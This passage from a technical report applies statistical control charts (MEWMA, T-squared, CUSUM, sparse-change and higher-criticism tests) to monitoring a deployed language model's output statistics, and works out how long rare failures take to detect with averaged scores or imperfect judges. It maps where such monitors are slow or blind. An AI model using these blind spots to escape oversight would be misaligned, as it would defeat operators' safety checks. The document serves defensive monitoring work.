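| 2 | 6.9 | 4.4 | 21 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 5.2 | 4.3 |

With daily data and two statistics, MEWMA detects a shift of size 1 in a week and a half, while T-squared takes six weeks. T-squared is faster only for the shift of size 3, and by less than a day. With ten statistics, MEWMA is faster for every shift size in the table. Knoth explains that a shift of a given size is smaller relative to the noise when there are more statistics, so a chart with memory has a larger advantage.

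A gradual shift is closer to what people usually mean by drift. Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems*, tested MEWMA on such a shift by slowly moving computing power between the 11 components of a running software system. One chart tracked each component's share of the total, and another tracked the logarithms of the ratios between the shares. Both detected the change in all 250 runs. The log-ratio chart signalled earlier in 207 runs and later in three, with an average lead of 1.25 measurement cycles, or about 50 seconds. It gave nine false alarms in the 250 control runs, compared with six for the raw-share chart. With a stricter limit that made the false alarms equal, it still led by almost one cycle. The company might try the same transformation on statistics that are shares of a total, such as the proportions of requests that the model answers,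 refuses or answers in part.

### Choosing the smoothing constant

Lucas and Saccucci recommend first choosing an in-control ARL and the size of shift that the chart should catch quickly. The analyst then looks up the λ that detects this shift soonest and checks how the chart performs on other shifts. Their figures for one statistic, with an in-control ARL of 500, show the trade-off involved in each choice of λ.

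| λ | Multiplier for a sustained shift | Multiplier for a one-day spike | ARL, shift of 0.5 | ARL, shift of 1 | ARL, shift of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 201 | 54.6 | 2.15 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.75 | 88.8 | 17.5 | 1.93 |
| 0.2 | 9 | 0.36 | 41.8 | 10.5 | 2.38 |
| 0.1 | 19 | 0.19 | 31.3 | 10.3 | 2.87 |
| 0.05 | 39 | 0.10 | 28.8 | 11.4 | 3.50 |

The best λ is about 0.05 for a shift of half a standard deviation, 0.12 to 0.15 for one standard deviation, and about 0.7 for three. Knoth finds that values between 0.1 and 0.2, which are commonly used to monitor one statistic, also suit several statistics when the shift has a size of about 1. The best λ falls as the number of statistics rises, from 0.104 for four to 0.086 for ten at an in-control ARL of 500.

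Smoothing is useful even for an operator who collects a million outputs a day. Lucas and Saccucci point out that if all the noise came from sampling, a larger sample would make a plain Shewhart chart sensitive enough. But they note that in many chemical processes part of the variation is between sampling periods, and a larger sample doesn't reduce that part. Similarly, nearly all the variation in the company's refusal rate comes from differences between days. Collecting ten million outputs a day wouldn't reduce that variation, but averaging over several days does.

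Adaptive charts avoid committing to one λ by giving the newest observation more weight when it lies far from the running average. *An Adaptive Multivariate Functional EWMA Control Chart* (2024) compared such a chart with a Shewhart chart and with charts that used fixed values of λ from 0.1 to 0.5, on simulated curves with six sizes of shift. Averaged over the six sizes, the adaptive chart's delay was closest to that of the best chart for each size.

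### Inertia

A chart with memory can be slow to detect a shift if its average is already on the opposite side of zero when the shift begins, a problem statisticians call inertia. With two statistics and λ = 0.1, the average can move up to 0.67 daily standard deviations from zero by chance before the chart signals. If it is almost that far out when a shift of size 1 begins in the opposite direction, it has to return to zero and then reach the limit on the other side. Ignoring noise, this takes 16 days, compared with 11 for an average that starts at zero.

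The effect is more serious for a single bad day. *The Monitoring of Linear Profiles and the Inertial Properties of Control Charts*, a dissertation, proposes a measure called signal resistance, the largest deviation that may fail to cause an immediate signal. In this example it is 3.3 standard deviations for the T-squared chart. It is 12.8 for MEWMA, because the spike gets only a small weight in the average and must also offset the average's existing displacement in the opposite direction. If the average were at zero, a spike of 6.7 would be enough.

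Sources disagree about how often inertia matters in practice. Knoth finds that the average is unlikely to be near its worst position when a change begins, and even less likely with many statistics. The dissertation argues that under realistic assumptions the worst case is as informative as typical performance. This disagreement makes little difference to the choice of chart for small sustained shifts. With λ chosen for the worst case, Knoth's worst-case ARL for a shift of size 1 is 12.7 with two statistics and 20.4 with ten, compared with 42 and 93 for the T-squared chart. However, MEWMA detects spikes poorly even when its average is at zero beforehand.

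Lowry and colleagues therefore advise always running a T-squared chart beside MEWMA. Two charts produce more false alarms than one, but the company can keep the overall in-control ARL at roughly 370 days or longer by setting each chart's ARL to 740 days. For two statistics, this raises the T-squared limit from 11.8 to 13.2, so the spike needed to cross it grows only from 3.4 to 3.6. Lucas and Saccucci recommend a similar combination for one statistic. They also describe a "robust" version that protects against signals from occasional outliers. That suits a factory whose gauges sometimes misread, but it would be a poor choice for an operator worried about a single very bad day.

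### Multivariate CUSUM

The CUSUM chart also has multivariate forms, including one that Ronald Crosier proposed in 1988. Each day, the analyst adds each variable's deviation to its running sum, then measures how far the sums are from zero, scaled by the covariance matrix. If this distance is below an allowance k, the analyst resets the sums to zero. Otherwise the analyst shrinks them to reduce the distance by k, and the chart signals if the remaining distance exceeds a limit. Ordinary fluctuations rarely accumulate for long, while a sustained shift adds more each day than the allowance removes.

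Lowry and colleagues found that MEWMA and multivariate CUSUM have similar ARLs for a shift in the means, and Lucas and Saccucci found the same for univariate EWMA and CUSUM. Multivariate CUSUM also has inertia, so the advice to add a T-squared chart applies to both multivariate charts.

### Data that are not normal

Averaging helps with skewed data, because a weighted sum of many independent days is closer to a normal distribution than any one of them. An exponential distribution, for example, has many low values and a long tail of high ones. A statistic with this distribution would give a false alarm on a 3-sigma chart about every 55 days, compared with every 370 for a normal distribution. Its skewness, a measure of asymmetry that is zero for a normal distribution, is 2. A moving average with λ = 0.1 reduces this to 0.6, and one with λ = 0.02 reduces it to 0.3.

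According to Maravelakis and Panaretos, Stoumbos and Sullivan (2002) and Testik, Runger and Borror (2003) both found that a properly designed MEWMA chart is robust to non-normality. The 2003 paper, *Robustness properties of multivariate EWMA control charts*, examined the chart on heavy-tailed data from a multivariate t distribution and skewed data from a multivariate gamma distribution. *Common Multivariate Control Charts*, citing the 2002 study, says λ must be sufficiently small for the chart to be robust. The skewness figures above suggest a value well below 0.1 for strongly skewed data.

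However, a small λ slows the response to large shifts and increases inertia. In Lucas and Saccucci's figures, a shift of three standard deviations takes an average of 4.0 observations to detect at λ = 0.03, compared with 2.15 on a Shewhart chart. For a count of very rare failures, even an average over several weeks may depend on one or two events, which is too few for its distribution to be close to normal.

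The T-squared chart that runs beside MEWMA doesn't average over days, so skewed or heavy-tailed statistics will cause false alarms at the textbook limit. Raising the limit to stop them makes the chart less sensitive to the isolated bad days it is meant to catch.

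## What if only a few of many output statistics change?

T-squared and MEWMA both add up the deviations of all the charted statistics. If an update changes only the number of tool calls per conversation, the company's other 49 statistics add only noise to the total. The more such statistics there are, the larger the change must be for the chart to detect it.

### How unchanged statistics hide a change

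Suppose a T² chart tracks 50 independent statistics with a known baseline. On an ordinary day, T² averages 50, with a standard deviation of 10. If one statistic shifts by three of its own standard deviations, the average T² rises by 3² = 9, which is less than one standard deviation of T². On a chart of that statistic alone, T² averages 1 with a standard deviation of about 1.4, so the same increase is more than six standard deviations.

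With a false-alarm rate of 0.27 per cent, the T-squared chart signals on about 3 per cent of days after the shift. A chart of the shifted statistic alone would signal on 50 per cent of days, but the company would have to know beforehand which statistic to watch.

A maximum chart can be used without knowing in advance which statistic will shift. It computes the z-score of every statistic and signals when the largest absolute value exceeds a limit. For 50 statistics, the limit has to be 4.04 instead of 3 to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 0.27 per cent. The shifted statistic exceeds that limit on about 15 per cent of days, so the average wait for a signal is about a week, compared with a month for T-squared and two days for a chart of that statistic alone.

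| Number of statistics, one of which shifts by 3 | Daily chance of a signal: T-squared | Daily chance of a signal: maximum chart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 39% | 42% |
| 10 | 14% | 26% |
| 50 | 3% | 15% |
| 200 | 1% | 9% |

The maximum chart also loses power as statistics are added, but more slowly than T-squared. With 50 statistics, it has an even chance of detecting a shift of 4.0 standard deviations on a given day, while T-squared needs a shift of 5.8 for the same chance.

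MEWMA has the same weakness for smaller shifts. With λ = 0.1, a sustained shift of 0.7 standard deviations in one statistic eventually adds about 9 to the charted value. When nothing has changed, that value also averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10. The company could instead smooth each statistic separately and chart the largest of the 50 averages.

A short baseline widens the gap. With 100 baseline days, the T-squared limit for 50 statistics rises from 82 to 223. The maximum chart's limit rises only from 4.0 to about 4.2, because that chart doesn't need the covariances.

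### Selecting the statistics that moved

A maximum chart uses only the largest statistic, so it ignores evidence from the others when three or four have shifted. Variable-selection charts first estimate which statistics have shifted and then test only those. *High-Dimensional Process Monitoring and Fault Isolation via Variable Selection* (Wang and Jiang, 2009) sets a maximum number s of statistics that may have shifted. Each day, the method finds the set of at most s shifts that best fits the data. The chart plots how much accounting for those shifts reduces T².

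For independent statistics, the variable-selection chart is equivalent to the maximum chart when s = 1 and to T-squared when s = 50. When the statistics are correlated, the chart also accounts for the correlation. On the day when refusals and length were both two standard deviations above their means, despite a correlation of −0.8, a maximum chart would record a z-score of 2, or 4 when squared. The variable-selection chart with s = 1 gives 36, because a shift in either statistic alone would explain 36 of the T² of 40.

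Zou and Qiu (2009), in *Multivariate Statistical Process Control Using LASSO*, avoid fixing the number of shifted statistics in advance. They start from the MEWMA average Z and choose the list of shifts m that minimises

(Z − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (Z − m) + γ × (a weighted sum of the absolute values of the shifts).

The first term measures how badly the estimated shifts fit the data. The second is the LASSO (least absolute shrinkage and selection operator) penalty, which sets most of the estimated shifts to exactly zero. A larger γ leaves fewer nonzero shifts. The chart computes a result for each of several values of γ and uses the one that gives the strongest evidence of a change, after adjusting for how much each result varies on ordinary days.

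In *A robust multivariate EWMA control chart for detecting sparse mean shifts*, Liang, Xiang and Pu rate this chart the best overall among those that assume normal data, then propose a robust chart for the same problem. Operators whose statistics have heavy tails have good reason to prefer a robust chart, because any method that looks for a few large deviations will also find outliers.

### Giving small deviations less weight

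Another approach keeps all the statistics in the sum but reduces the contribution of those that have barely moved. Xie and Siegmund (2012), in *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection*, assume that a change affects each data stream with probability p₀. For a change at a supposed time k, let Uₙ be the average deviation of stream n since then, measured in standard errors. Their statistic is

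the largest value, over all k, of Σₙ log(1 − p₀ + p₀ exp(Uₙ²/2)),

where negative values of Uₙ count as zero because the method looks only for increases. An operator who cares about both directions could run a second copy for decreases.

If p₀ = 1, each stream contributes Uₙ²/2, so the sum is half of a T-squared statistic for the averages. With p₀ = 0.1, a stream one standard error above its mean contributes 0.06, while a stream three standard errors above contributes 2.3, about 36 times as much, compared with nine times as much in T-squared. Lowering p₀ therefore shrinks the noise from unchanged streams much more than the signal from the changed ones.

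*Second-Order Asymptotic Optimality in Multisensor Sequential Change Detection* (2014) states that p₀ in Xie and Siegmund's rule cannot be interpreted as the proportion of affected sensors (here, output statistics). The paper offers a related rule in which the parameter does have that meaning, and suggests setting it to L/K if exactly L of K sensors will change and L/(2K) if at most L will.

Xie and Siegmund found that results were fairly similar for different values of p₀, and that too large a value seemed to do less harm than one that was too small. To cover a wider range, they also ran two copies of the procedure with different values of p₀ and signalled when either crossed its limit. With 400 streams and an ARL of about 10,000, a single copy with p₀ = 0.1 took 23.3 observations to detect a shift of 1.5 standard deviations in one stream, while a pair with p₀ = 0.02 and 0.33 took 17.8.

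### Thresholds without a fixed window

The mixture method has to consider every possible start of the change, so Xie and Siegmund limit the search to a window, 200 observations long in their simulations. A very small shift may take longer than that to detect. *High-dimensional, multiscale online changepoint detection* (Chen, Wang and Samworth, 2020) presents a method called ocd, whose memory and computing time per observation do not grow with the length of the record.

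It runs a CUSUM on each statistic for several possible sizes of shift, upwards and downwards. The time since a CUSUM last restarted from zero is an estimate of how long ago the change began. The method adds up every other statistic over that same period and standardises the sums. It then signals if any of three quantities crosses its limit:

- the largest CUSUM, which suits a change concentrated in one statistic
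- the sum of the squared standardised sums, keeping only those larger than √(2 log p) in absolute value, where p is the number of statistics
- the same sum with nothing left out, which suits a change spread over many statistics

For 50 statistics, the threshold √(2 log p) is 2.8, a level that a typical unchanged statistic rarely reaches.

Chen, Wang and Samworth tested the three parts with 100 independent statistics and an ARL of 5,000. The next table gives average delays for changes of total size 1, where total size is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts.

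| Statistics that shift | Largest CUSUM | Sum above the threshold | Full sum | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.6 | 47.4 | 74.4 | 39.1 |
| 10 | 69.7 | 52.4 | 72.6 | 50.4 |
| 100 | 169.9 | 94.9 | 75.2 | 73.1 |

The full sum takes about 75 observations to detect a change, however the change is distributed across the statistics, just as the ARL of a T-squared chart depends only on the total size of a shift. The largest CUSUM takes four times as long when the change is spread over all 100 statistics as when it is in one. Combining the three adds almost no delay.

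The fixed window matters most for weak changes. When five statistics shifted with a total size of 1, Chen, Wang and Samworth measured similar delays for ocd (46.9 observations) and the mixture method (47.3). When the total size was 0.25, ocd took 584 observations and the mixture method took 2,147. A longer window would help but require more computation.

### Counting small P-values

Higher criticism tests for an excess of small P-values. A statistic's P-value is the probability that it would deviate at least as far as it did if nothing had changed. Among 50 unchanged statistics, we would expect an average of only 0.5 P-values below 0.01. Five would be 6.4 standard deviations above that, even if none of the five looks extraordinary alone.

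The method repeats this comparison at every observed P-value and keeps the largest result:

HC = the largest value, over n, of √N × (n/N − πₙ) / √(πₙ(1 − πₙ)).

Here N is the number of statistics and πₙ is the nth smallest P-value. In *Higher-Criticism for Sparse Multi-Stream Change-Point Detection*, Gong, Kipnis and Xie (2024) apply higher criticism at each time step to P-values from a separate change test on each stream, considering only the smallest fifth. The streams suspected of having changed are the n with the smallest P-values, where n is the one that gives the largest value. The method needs no estimate of how many streams will change.

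The limit for higher criticism (HC) has to be high. With 50 statistics, a single P-value of 0.00005 raises HC to 20, and chance alone produces a P-value that small on about one day in 400. To keep false alarms to 0.27 per cent of days, the company would need a limit of nearly 20, so the day with five P-values just below 0.01 would not signal. At a false alarm rate this low, higher criticism behaves much like a maximum chart.

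### Delays on a common test

Several papers use the same test, with 100 independent normal streams, an ARL of about 5,000, and a shift of one standard deviation in some of the streams. The table also includes a method from *Optimal Sequential Detection by Sparsity Likelihood* (Huang, 2023). The method turns each stream's P-value into a score that rises steeply as the P-value approaches zero, then adds up the scores. Because it starts from P-values, it also works for data that are not normal.

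| Method | Results from | 1 stream shifts | 3 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over all streams (p₀ = 1) | Xie and Siegmund | 52.3 | 18.7 | 6.7 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Largest stream | Xie and Siegmund | 25.5 | 18.1 | 12.6 | 9.6 | 7.2 |
| Mixture (p₀ = 0.1) | Xie and Siegmund | 31.6 | 14.2 | 6.7 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Sparsity likelihood | Huang | 25.9 | 13.3 | 6.0 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| ocd | Gong and colleagues | 37.2 | 15.8 | 6.5 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
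| Smallest P-value | Gong and colleagues | 18.2 | 12.2 | 8.0 | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Higher criticism | Gong and colleagues | 16.3 | 10.3 | 6.4 | 4.0 | 2.3 |

Rows from different papers are not exactly comparable. For instance, when Gong and colleagues reran the mixture method, its delays were about one observation shorter than originally reported.

The sum over all streams takes twice as long as the largest stream to detect a shift in one stream, but less than a third as long to detect a shift in all 100. The mixture method and the sparsity likelihood do reasonably well across this range, so they are safer if the company doesn't know what kind of change to expect.

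Higher criticism has the shortest delays when one or three streams change, but much of that advantage probably comes from the test applied to each stream. Charting the smallest P-value is also a maximum chart, and it took 18.2 observations, compared with 25.5 for Xie and Siegmund's version. The CUSUM that Gong and colleagues describe assumes the size of the shift is known, whereas Xie and Siegmund estimate it from the data.

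The reported limits also raise a doubt about the comparison between higher criticism and the smallest P-value. For 100 streams, the limit for higher criticism is 9.93, which a single P-value of 0.0001 would reach under the formula above. The other chart signals only below about 0.00003. Higher criticism should therefore give more false alarms, yet the paper lists almost the same ARL for both. (The paper prints a slightly different formula, with n/N in place of πₙ in the denominator, but that version could never exceed 5 with 100 streams.)

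With 10,000 streams, the two limits agree and the advantage almost disappears. Both methods took 25.8 observations to detect a shift in one stream. For a shift in ten streams, they took 12.4 and 12.7. The mixture method took 64.5 observations for one stream and 13.9 for ten, but it was faster when 100 streams shifted, taking 4.0 observations compared with 6.7 for higher criticism. Gong and colleagues also tried a plain sum of the logarithms of the P-values, which gives every stream the same weight. When one stream in 10,000 shifted, this sum gave no signal within 1,000 observations in any run.

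### How large must the shift be?

Some changes are too small for any method to detect, and statisticians call the dividing line the detection boundary. Let p be the number of independent statistics, k the number that shift, d the total size of the shift, and m the number of days since it began. Enikeeva and Harchaoui (2013), in *High-Dimensional Change-Point Detection with Sparse Alternatives*, studied tests on a completed record. With a long baseline, their result says that detection requires roughly

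m × d² > the smaller of √p and k log(p/k),

apart from constant factors.

The two terms correspond to two ways of looking for a change. Adding up all the statistics produces noise of order √p, which the change has to exceed. Searching for the k statistics that moved avoids most of that noise, but some of the many possible sets of k will look unusual by chance. The logarithm of the number of sets is roughly k log(p/k). The search works better when k is well below √p, and the sum works better when k is larger. If m × d² is far below both terms, no test does better than guessing.

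Chen, Wang and Samworth found a similar switch for live monitoring. For a shift of fixed total size, their upper bound on the average delay grows in proportion to k until k reaches about √p. After that it stays level, apart from logarithmic factors. For the company's 50 statistics, √p is about 7.

A more precise version gives the size of shift needed in each affected statistic. Write k as p^(1−β), so that a larger β means a sparser change. If all k statistics shift by μ standard deviations, detection within m days requires

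μ > √(2ρ log p / m),

where ρ = β − 1/2 for β between 1/2 and 3/4, and ρ = (1 − √(1 − β))² for β between 3/4 and 1. Gong and colleagues proved that higher criticism reaches this boundary as p grows. They also proved that no chart built from the same kinds of P-values can signal sooner and still be informative.

When ten of 10,000 statistics shift, β = 3/4 and ρ = 1/4, so a method could detect the change in one day if each shifted by more than 2.1 standard deviations. If only one statistic shifted, ρ would be close to 1 and the shift would have to be about 4.3 standard deviations. Waiting m days divides the required shift by √m, so a shift of one standard deviation in ten statistics should take about five days to detect.

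In the simulations it took 12.4 observations. The theory assumes a very large p and a monitoring period that is short compared with log p, so it leaves out most of the effect of requiring a long ARL. The same effect appears in the company's example, where the formula for one statistic in 50 gives a boundary of about 2.8 standard deviations for a single day, but the maximum chart's limit is 4.0 because the company wants only about one false alarm a year.

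Huang found that when the required ARL is extremely long and very few streams change, the detection delay of any method is at least about 2 log(ARL)/(kμ²), where k is the number of streams that shift and μ is the size of the shift. The number of unchanged streams doesn't affect this bound, because the evidence needed to raise an alarm when false alarms must be so rare is more than enough to find the affected streams. The bound is halved if twice as many streams shift, and quartered if the shift is twice as large.

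### When T-squared is the better choice

T-squared does better than the maximum chart when many statistics shift slightly. Suppose all 50 of the company's statistics shift by 0.8 standard deviations, perhaps because a new model version behaves a little differently in every respect. T-squared signals on about 47 per cent of days and the maximum chart on about 3 per cent.

When the shifts are large, T-squared can outperform the maximum chart even if only a few statistics change. If three of the 50 shift by three standard deviations, the maximum chart signals on 38 per cent of days and T-squared on 34 per cent. If four shift, or 8 per cent of the statistics, T-squared signals on 57 per cent of days and the maximum chart on 48 per cent.

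T-squared can also be better than a maximum chart when only one statistic shifts, if the others normally predict it. Suppose the other 49 statistics account for 90 per cent of the variance in the mean number of tool calls. If tool calls alone shift by three standard deviations, their mean is then 9.5 standard deviations of the prediction error away from the value the others predict. The shift adds 90 to T², compared with 9 if the statistics were uncorrelated, and the chart signals almost every day. A maximum chart of the original statistics still misses the shift on most days because it doesn't use the prediction.

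Tveten and Glad (2019) use this effect in *Online Detection of Sparse Changes in High-Dimensional Data Streams Using Tailored Projections* by charting principal components instead of the original statistics. Tveten had earlier proved that, for two normally distributed statistics, the component that varies least before a change is the most sensitive to a change in one mean, an increase in one variance or a change in the correlation.

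For larger sets, Tveten and Glad simulate many possible changes and measure how much each one would alter the distribution of each component. They keep the most sensitive components, which almost always include some of those that vary least. They then apply a mixture method like Xie and Siegmund's to the means and variances of the chosen components. They set the limit using a procedure that allows for errors in the estimated baseline, which matters because a short baseline is least reliable for the low-variance components.

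The company can run T-squared and a maximum chart together. If it gives each chart half of the allowed false alarms, the maximum chart's limit rises from 4.0 to 4.2 and the T-squared limit from 82 to 85. The daily chance of detecting a shift of three standard deviations in one statistic is then at least 12 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for the maximum chart alone. For the small shift in all 50 statistics, the chance is at least 39 per cent, compared with 47 per cent for T-squared alone.

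## Can an average over outputs reveal a one-in-a-million failure?

The methods for sparse changes work if at least one charted statistic moves noticeably, but perhaps none will when only ten outputs in a million fail. Dorman and Gillman (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, point out that language models are now used so heavily that behaviour almost impossible to observe in testing will still occur after release. A daily average over a million outputs includes all of those failures, but gives each a weight of one in a million.

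### How a rare failure enters an average

Suppose each output gets a score, scaled so that normal outputs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Failures score d on average. If an extra share e of the outputs fails, the mean score rises by e × d. The mean of n independent scores has a standard error of 1/√n, so the shift in standard errors is

e × d × √n.

In the company's example, the failure rate rises from one in a million to one in 100,000, so e is nine in a million. If failures score 10 standard deviations above normal, which is a generous assumption, the mean of a day's million outputs rises by 0.000009 × 10 × 1,000 = 0.09 standard errors. A 3-sigma chart that gave a signal every 370 days on average would now give one every 356 days.

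The company needs n = 9/(e × d)² outputs for the shift to reach 3 standard errors. That is 1.1 billion outputs, or about 1,100 days of data. Because e is squared, a failure ten times rarer takes a hundred times as long to detect.

The same formula holds for a T-squared chart if d is the failure's distance from normal across all the scores, scaled by their covariance. A MEWMA chart with λ = 0.1 raises the shift from 0.09 to only 0.39. Averaging over 1,100 days would require a λ of about 0.002, and the company will probably have replaced the model before that many days have passed.

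The estimate of 1,100 days is optimistic because it assumes that all the noise comes from sampling and that the baseline is known exactly. If ordinary differences between days make the standard deviation of the daily mean five times as large, the wait is 25 times as long, or 76 years. If the baseline is estimated from 100 days, its mean has a standard error one-tenth that of a single day's mean. A shift of 0.09 daily standard errors can then never amount to more than 0.9 standard errors, however long the company waits.

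### Counting the failures

Now suppose a perfect judge marks every failure and nothing else. The company expects one failure a day, with a standard deviation of 1, but one day it counts ten. That count is 9 standard deviations above the expected value, whereas the mean score moves by only 0.09 standard errors.

If p is the normal failure rate, n outputs contain pn failures on average, with a standard deviation of √(pn). If the rate rises by e, we expect en extra failures, which reach 3 standard deviations when n = 9p/e². For a tenfold rise, e is 9p, and the formula reduces to n = 1/e. A tenfold rise in a failure that is ten times rarer therefore takes only ten times as many outputs to detect.

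In the example, 1/e is about 111,000 outputs, or less than three hours of traffic. This figure is rough because that many outputs contain only 0.1 failures on average before the change and 1.1 after it, and the normal approximation is poor for such small counts. The number of outputs needed still grows as 1/e, because detection takes a certain number of failures.

A judge's mark is also a score, equal to 1 or 0, so the first formula should cover it too. With a perfect judge, the score has a standard deviation of √p, or 0.001, so a failure is 1,000 standard deviations from the mean. This distance grows as failures get rarer, which changes the 1/e² law to a 1/e law.

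### A judge that makes mistakes

Suppose the judge also wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of normal outputs. This gives about 1,000 false flags a day, with a standard deviation of about 32. The nine extra failures a day raise the daily count by only 0.28 standard deviations, so it takes about 111 days of data for the shift in the average to reach 3 standard errors.

Chen and Yang give the general formula. Chen and Yang (2022), in *A New p-Control Chart with Measurement Error Correction*, consider an inspector who sometimes misclassifies products, and correct the observed defect rate for those errors. If f is the false-positive rate, m the share of failures missed and p* the share of outputs flagged, the corrected rate has variance p*(1 − p*)/(n(1 − f − m)²). For a rise of e to equal 3 standard errors,

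n = 9p*(1 − p*) / (e²(1 − f − m)²).

With a perfect judge, p* is the failure rate, so it shrinks in proportion to e and cancels one factor of e in 1/e². When false flags far outnumber failures, p* is roughly f, which doesn't depend on how rare the failure is, so nothing cancels and the 1/e² law applies again.

The table shows how many days the company would need to reach 3 standard errors for two tenfold rises in the failure rate, assuming that the judge misses nothing and the baseline is known.

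| What the company charts | False flags a day | From 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | From 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score, failures 10 standard deviations out | n/a | 1,100 | 110,000 |
| Flags, false-positive rate 1% | 10,000 | 1,100 | 110,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 111 | 11,000 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 11 | 1,100 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 1.2 | 112 |
| 0.0001% | 1 | 0.2 | 12 |
| Perfect judge | 0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

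A judge that wrongly flags 1 per cent of outputs is no better than the averaged score. To get most of the benefit of counting, the company needs a false-positive rate about as low as the failure rate.

Published detectors raise far too many false alarms to isolate one-in-a-million failures. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), a detector of failed agent runs operates at a false-positive rate of 10 per cent. A quarter of its alerts are correct when 5 per cent of runs fail, and 6 per cent are correct when 1 per cent fail. If one run in a million failed, about one in 160,000 of its alerts would be correct. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that look for made-up citations, reports that 24 of every 25 entries flagged by GPT-5.1 would be false alarms if 2 per cent of entries were bad. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught fewer bad entries, but its false-positive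 rate was much lower, and its flags were correct more than twice as often.

Missed failures also lengthen the wait. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a production judge for transaction agents that caught about a fifth of the failure patterns. With that recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the company's wait would rise from 111 days to about 2,800. The paper also warns that when such a judge flags nothing, the result puts no bound on the true failure rate unless people check some outputs independently.

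A cleverer analysis of the same flags would not help much. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2024) states that the number of samples the best possible test needs depends on how different the two distributions are, as measured by the Hellinger divergence. Apart from constant factors, the number is one over the squared Hellinger distance. For the company's flags before and after the change, this is about 210,000 outputs with the perfect judge and 50 million with the imperfect one.

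### Why the false-positive rate has to stay still

In principle the company could subtract the false flags. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest uses a language model to estimate the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. If the true share is θ, the labeller's recall is r and its false-flag rate is f, the measured share is rθ + f(1 − θ). Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also sets out for language-model judges.

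The correction removes the bias but doesn't speed up detection, because it multiplies the shift and the noise by the same factor. It also requires a precise value of the false-positive rate, f. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates the judge's error rates from a small labelled set. If the company checked 10,000 harmless outputs, its estimate of a 0.1 per cent false-positive rate would have a standard error of 0.03 percentage points, about 35 times the rise it wants to detect. Dobi and colleagues similarly conclude that estimating a small f precisely takes many validated negatives.

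The value of f isn't needed if it never changes, because the chart only compares new flag counts with old ones. But the baseline has to be long. With 100 baseline days, the average number of flags has a standard error of 3.2 a day, so nine extra failures a day can never reach 3 standard errors. With 1,000 baseline days, they reach it after about 125 new days.

A small drift in the false-positive rate f is a bigger problem. If f rises from 0.100 to 0.101 per cent, the judge adds ten false flags a day, more than the nine extra failures. More data won't distinguish the drift from the failures, because after 111 days the drift alone will have reached 3 standard errors.

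Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, study a general version of this problem, in which some share of the data is corrupted. They prove that, for certain pairs of distributions, slightly underestimating that share makes a standard robust test no better than guessing, because its two error probabilities add up to nearly 1 as data accumulate. They constructed those pairs to produce this failure, so the result doesn't show how common it is.

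Pinterest's experience suggests that drift is a problem in practice. Dobi and colleagues report that in many policy areas, day-to-day variation comes less from sampling error than from the labeller's decisions and changes in topic, and that labelling more items doesn't help when the labeller is the limiting factor. They treat any sudden rise as suspect, so staff rerun the labeller on the same items and send the positives that most influence the estimate to experts.

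The company could also have people review all 1,000 flags every day. If the reviewers wrongly confirmed 1 per cent of the false flags, only ten false flags a day would remain, and the wait would drop to about a day. This would be expensive, but far cheaper than reviewing a million outputs.

### Putting the failure count into T-squared

An operator might instead include the failure count among the statistics that T-squared combines. Whether this works depends on the expected number of failures per period.

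Suppose the company has a perfect judge and updates the chart every 1,000 outputs, or about every 86 seconds. The expected number of failures per period is 0.001, with a standard deviation of √0.001, or 0.032. A single failure is therefore about 32 standard deviations above the mean and adds about 1,000 to T². The limit for 50 statistics is 82, so the chart signals on every failure, about once a day before the change and ten times a day after it.

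The choice of limit no longer affects when the chart signals. On a chart of the count alone, limits of 3 and 30 standard deviations would produce the same signals. MEWMA has the same problem, because at λ = 0.1 a single failure still adds about 190 to its charted value.

*Control Charts for Attribute Data*, a teaching page from the software maker JMP, shows a chart of daily interrupts on which every interrupt plots as out of control. Fang, Khoo and Lee (2013), in *Synthetic-Type Control Charts for Time-Between-Events Monitoring*, list "meaningless control limits" and extra false alarms among the problems of traditional charts at defect rates of a few parts per million. They add that such charts fail to detect improvement because a count can't fall below zero.

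Having to estimate the baseline makes the problem worse. A baseline of 100 periods of 1,000 outputs has a 90 per cent chance of containing no failures. The estimated variance of the failure count is then zero, so the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse. If the baseline contains one failure, the next one will appear to be 10 standard deviations from the mean instead of 32.

Longer periods solve this but add delay. Levinson (2012), in *Are Your Attribute Control Charts Obsolete?*, says the normal approximation for counts works best with at least four to six expected events. The company would then plot one point every four to six days, or about one every six weeks for a failure ten times rarer.

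A daily count with a mean of 1 falls between these cases. A 3-sigma chart signals at five or more failures, which happens by chance about once every 270 days. If the mean rises to ten failures a day, the chart signals on 97 per cent of days.

The count still does better on its own chart. If failures rise only to four a day, the separate chart signals on 37 per cent of days, compared with about 12 per cent for a T-squared chart that combines the count with 49 independent statistics. Other charts designed for rare events avoid the normal approximation.

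### Slicing the traffic

Failures may come mostly from one kind of request, such as medical questions in one language. If all the extra failures fall in a slice that makes up a share s of the traffic, their share within it is e/s. The slice's mean then moves by

(e/s) × d × √(sn) = e × d × √n / √s.

For a slice of 1 per cent, the shift is 0.9 standard errors a day instead of 0.09. A maximum chart of all 100 slices needs a limit of 4.2 instead of 3, but the wait still drops from 1,100 days to 22. With the judge that makes 1,000 false flags a day, only about ten fall in the affected slice, and the wait drops from 111 days to two or three.

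Slicing turns a rare failure into a sparse change, so the methods for sparse changes apply.

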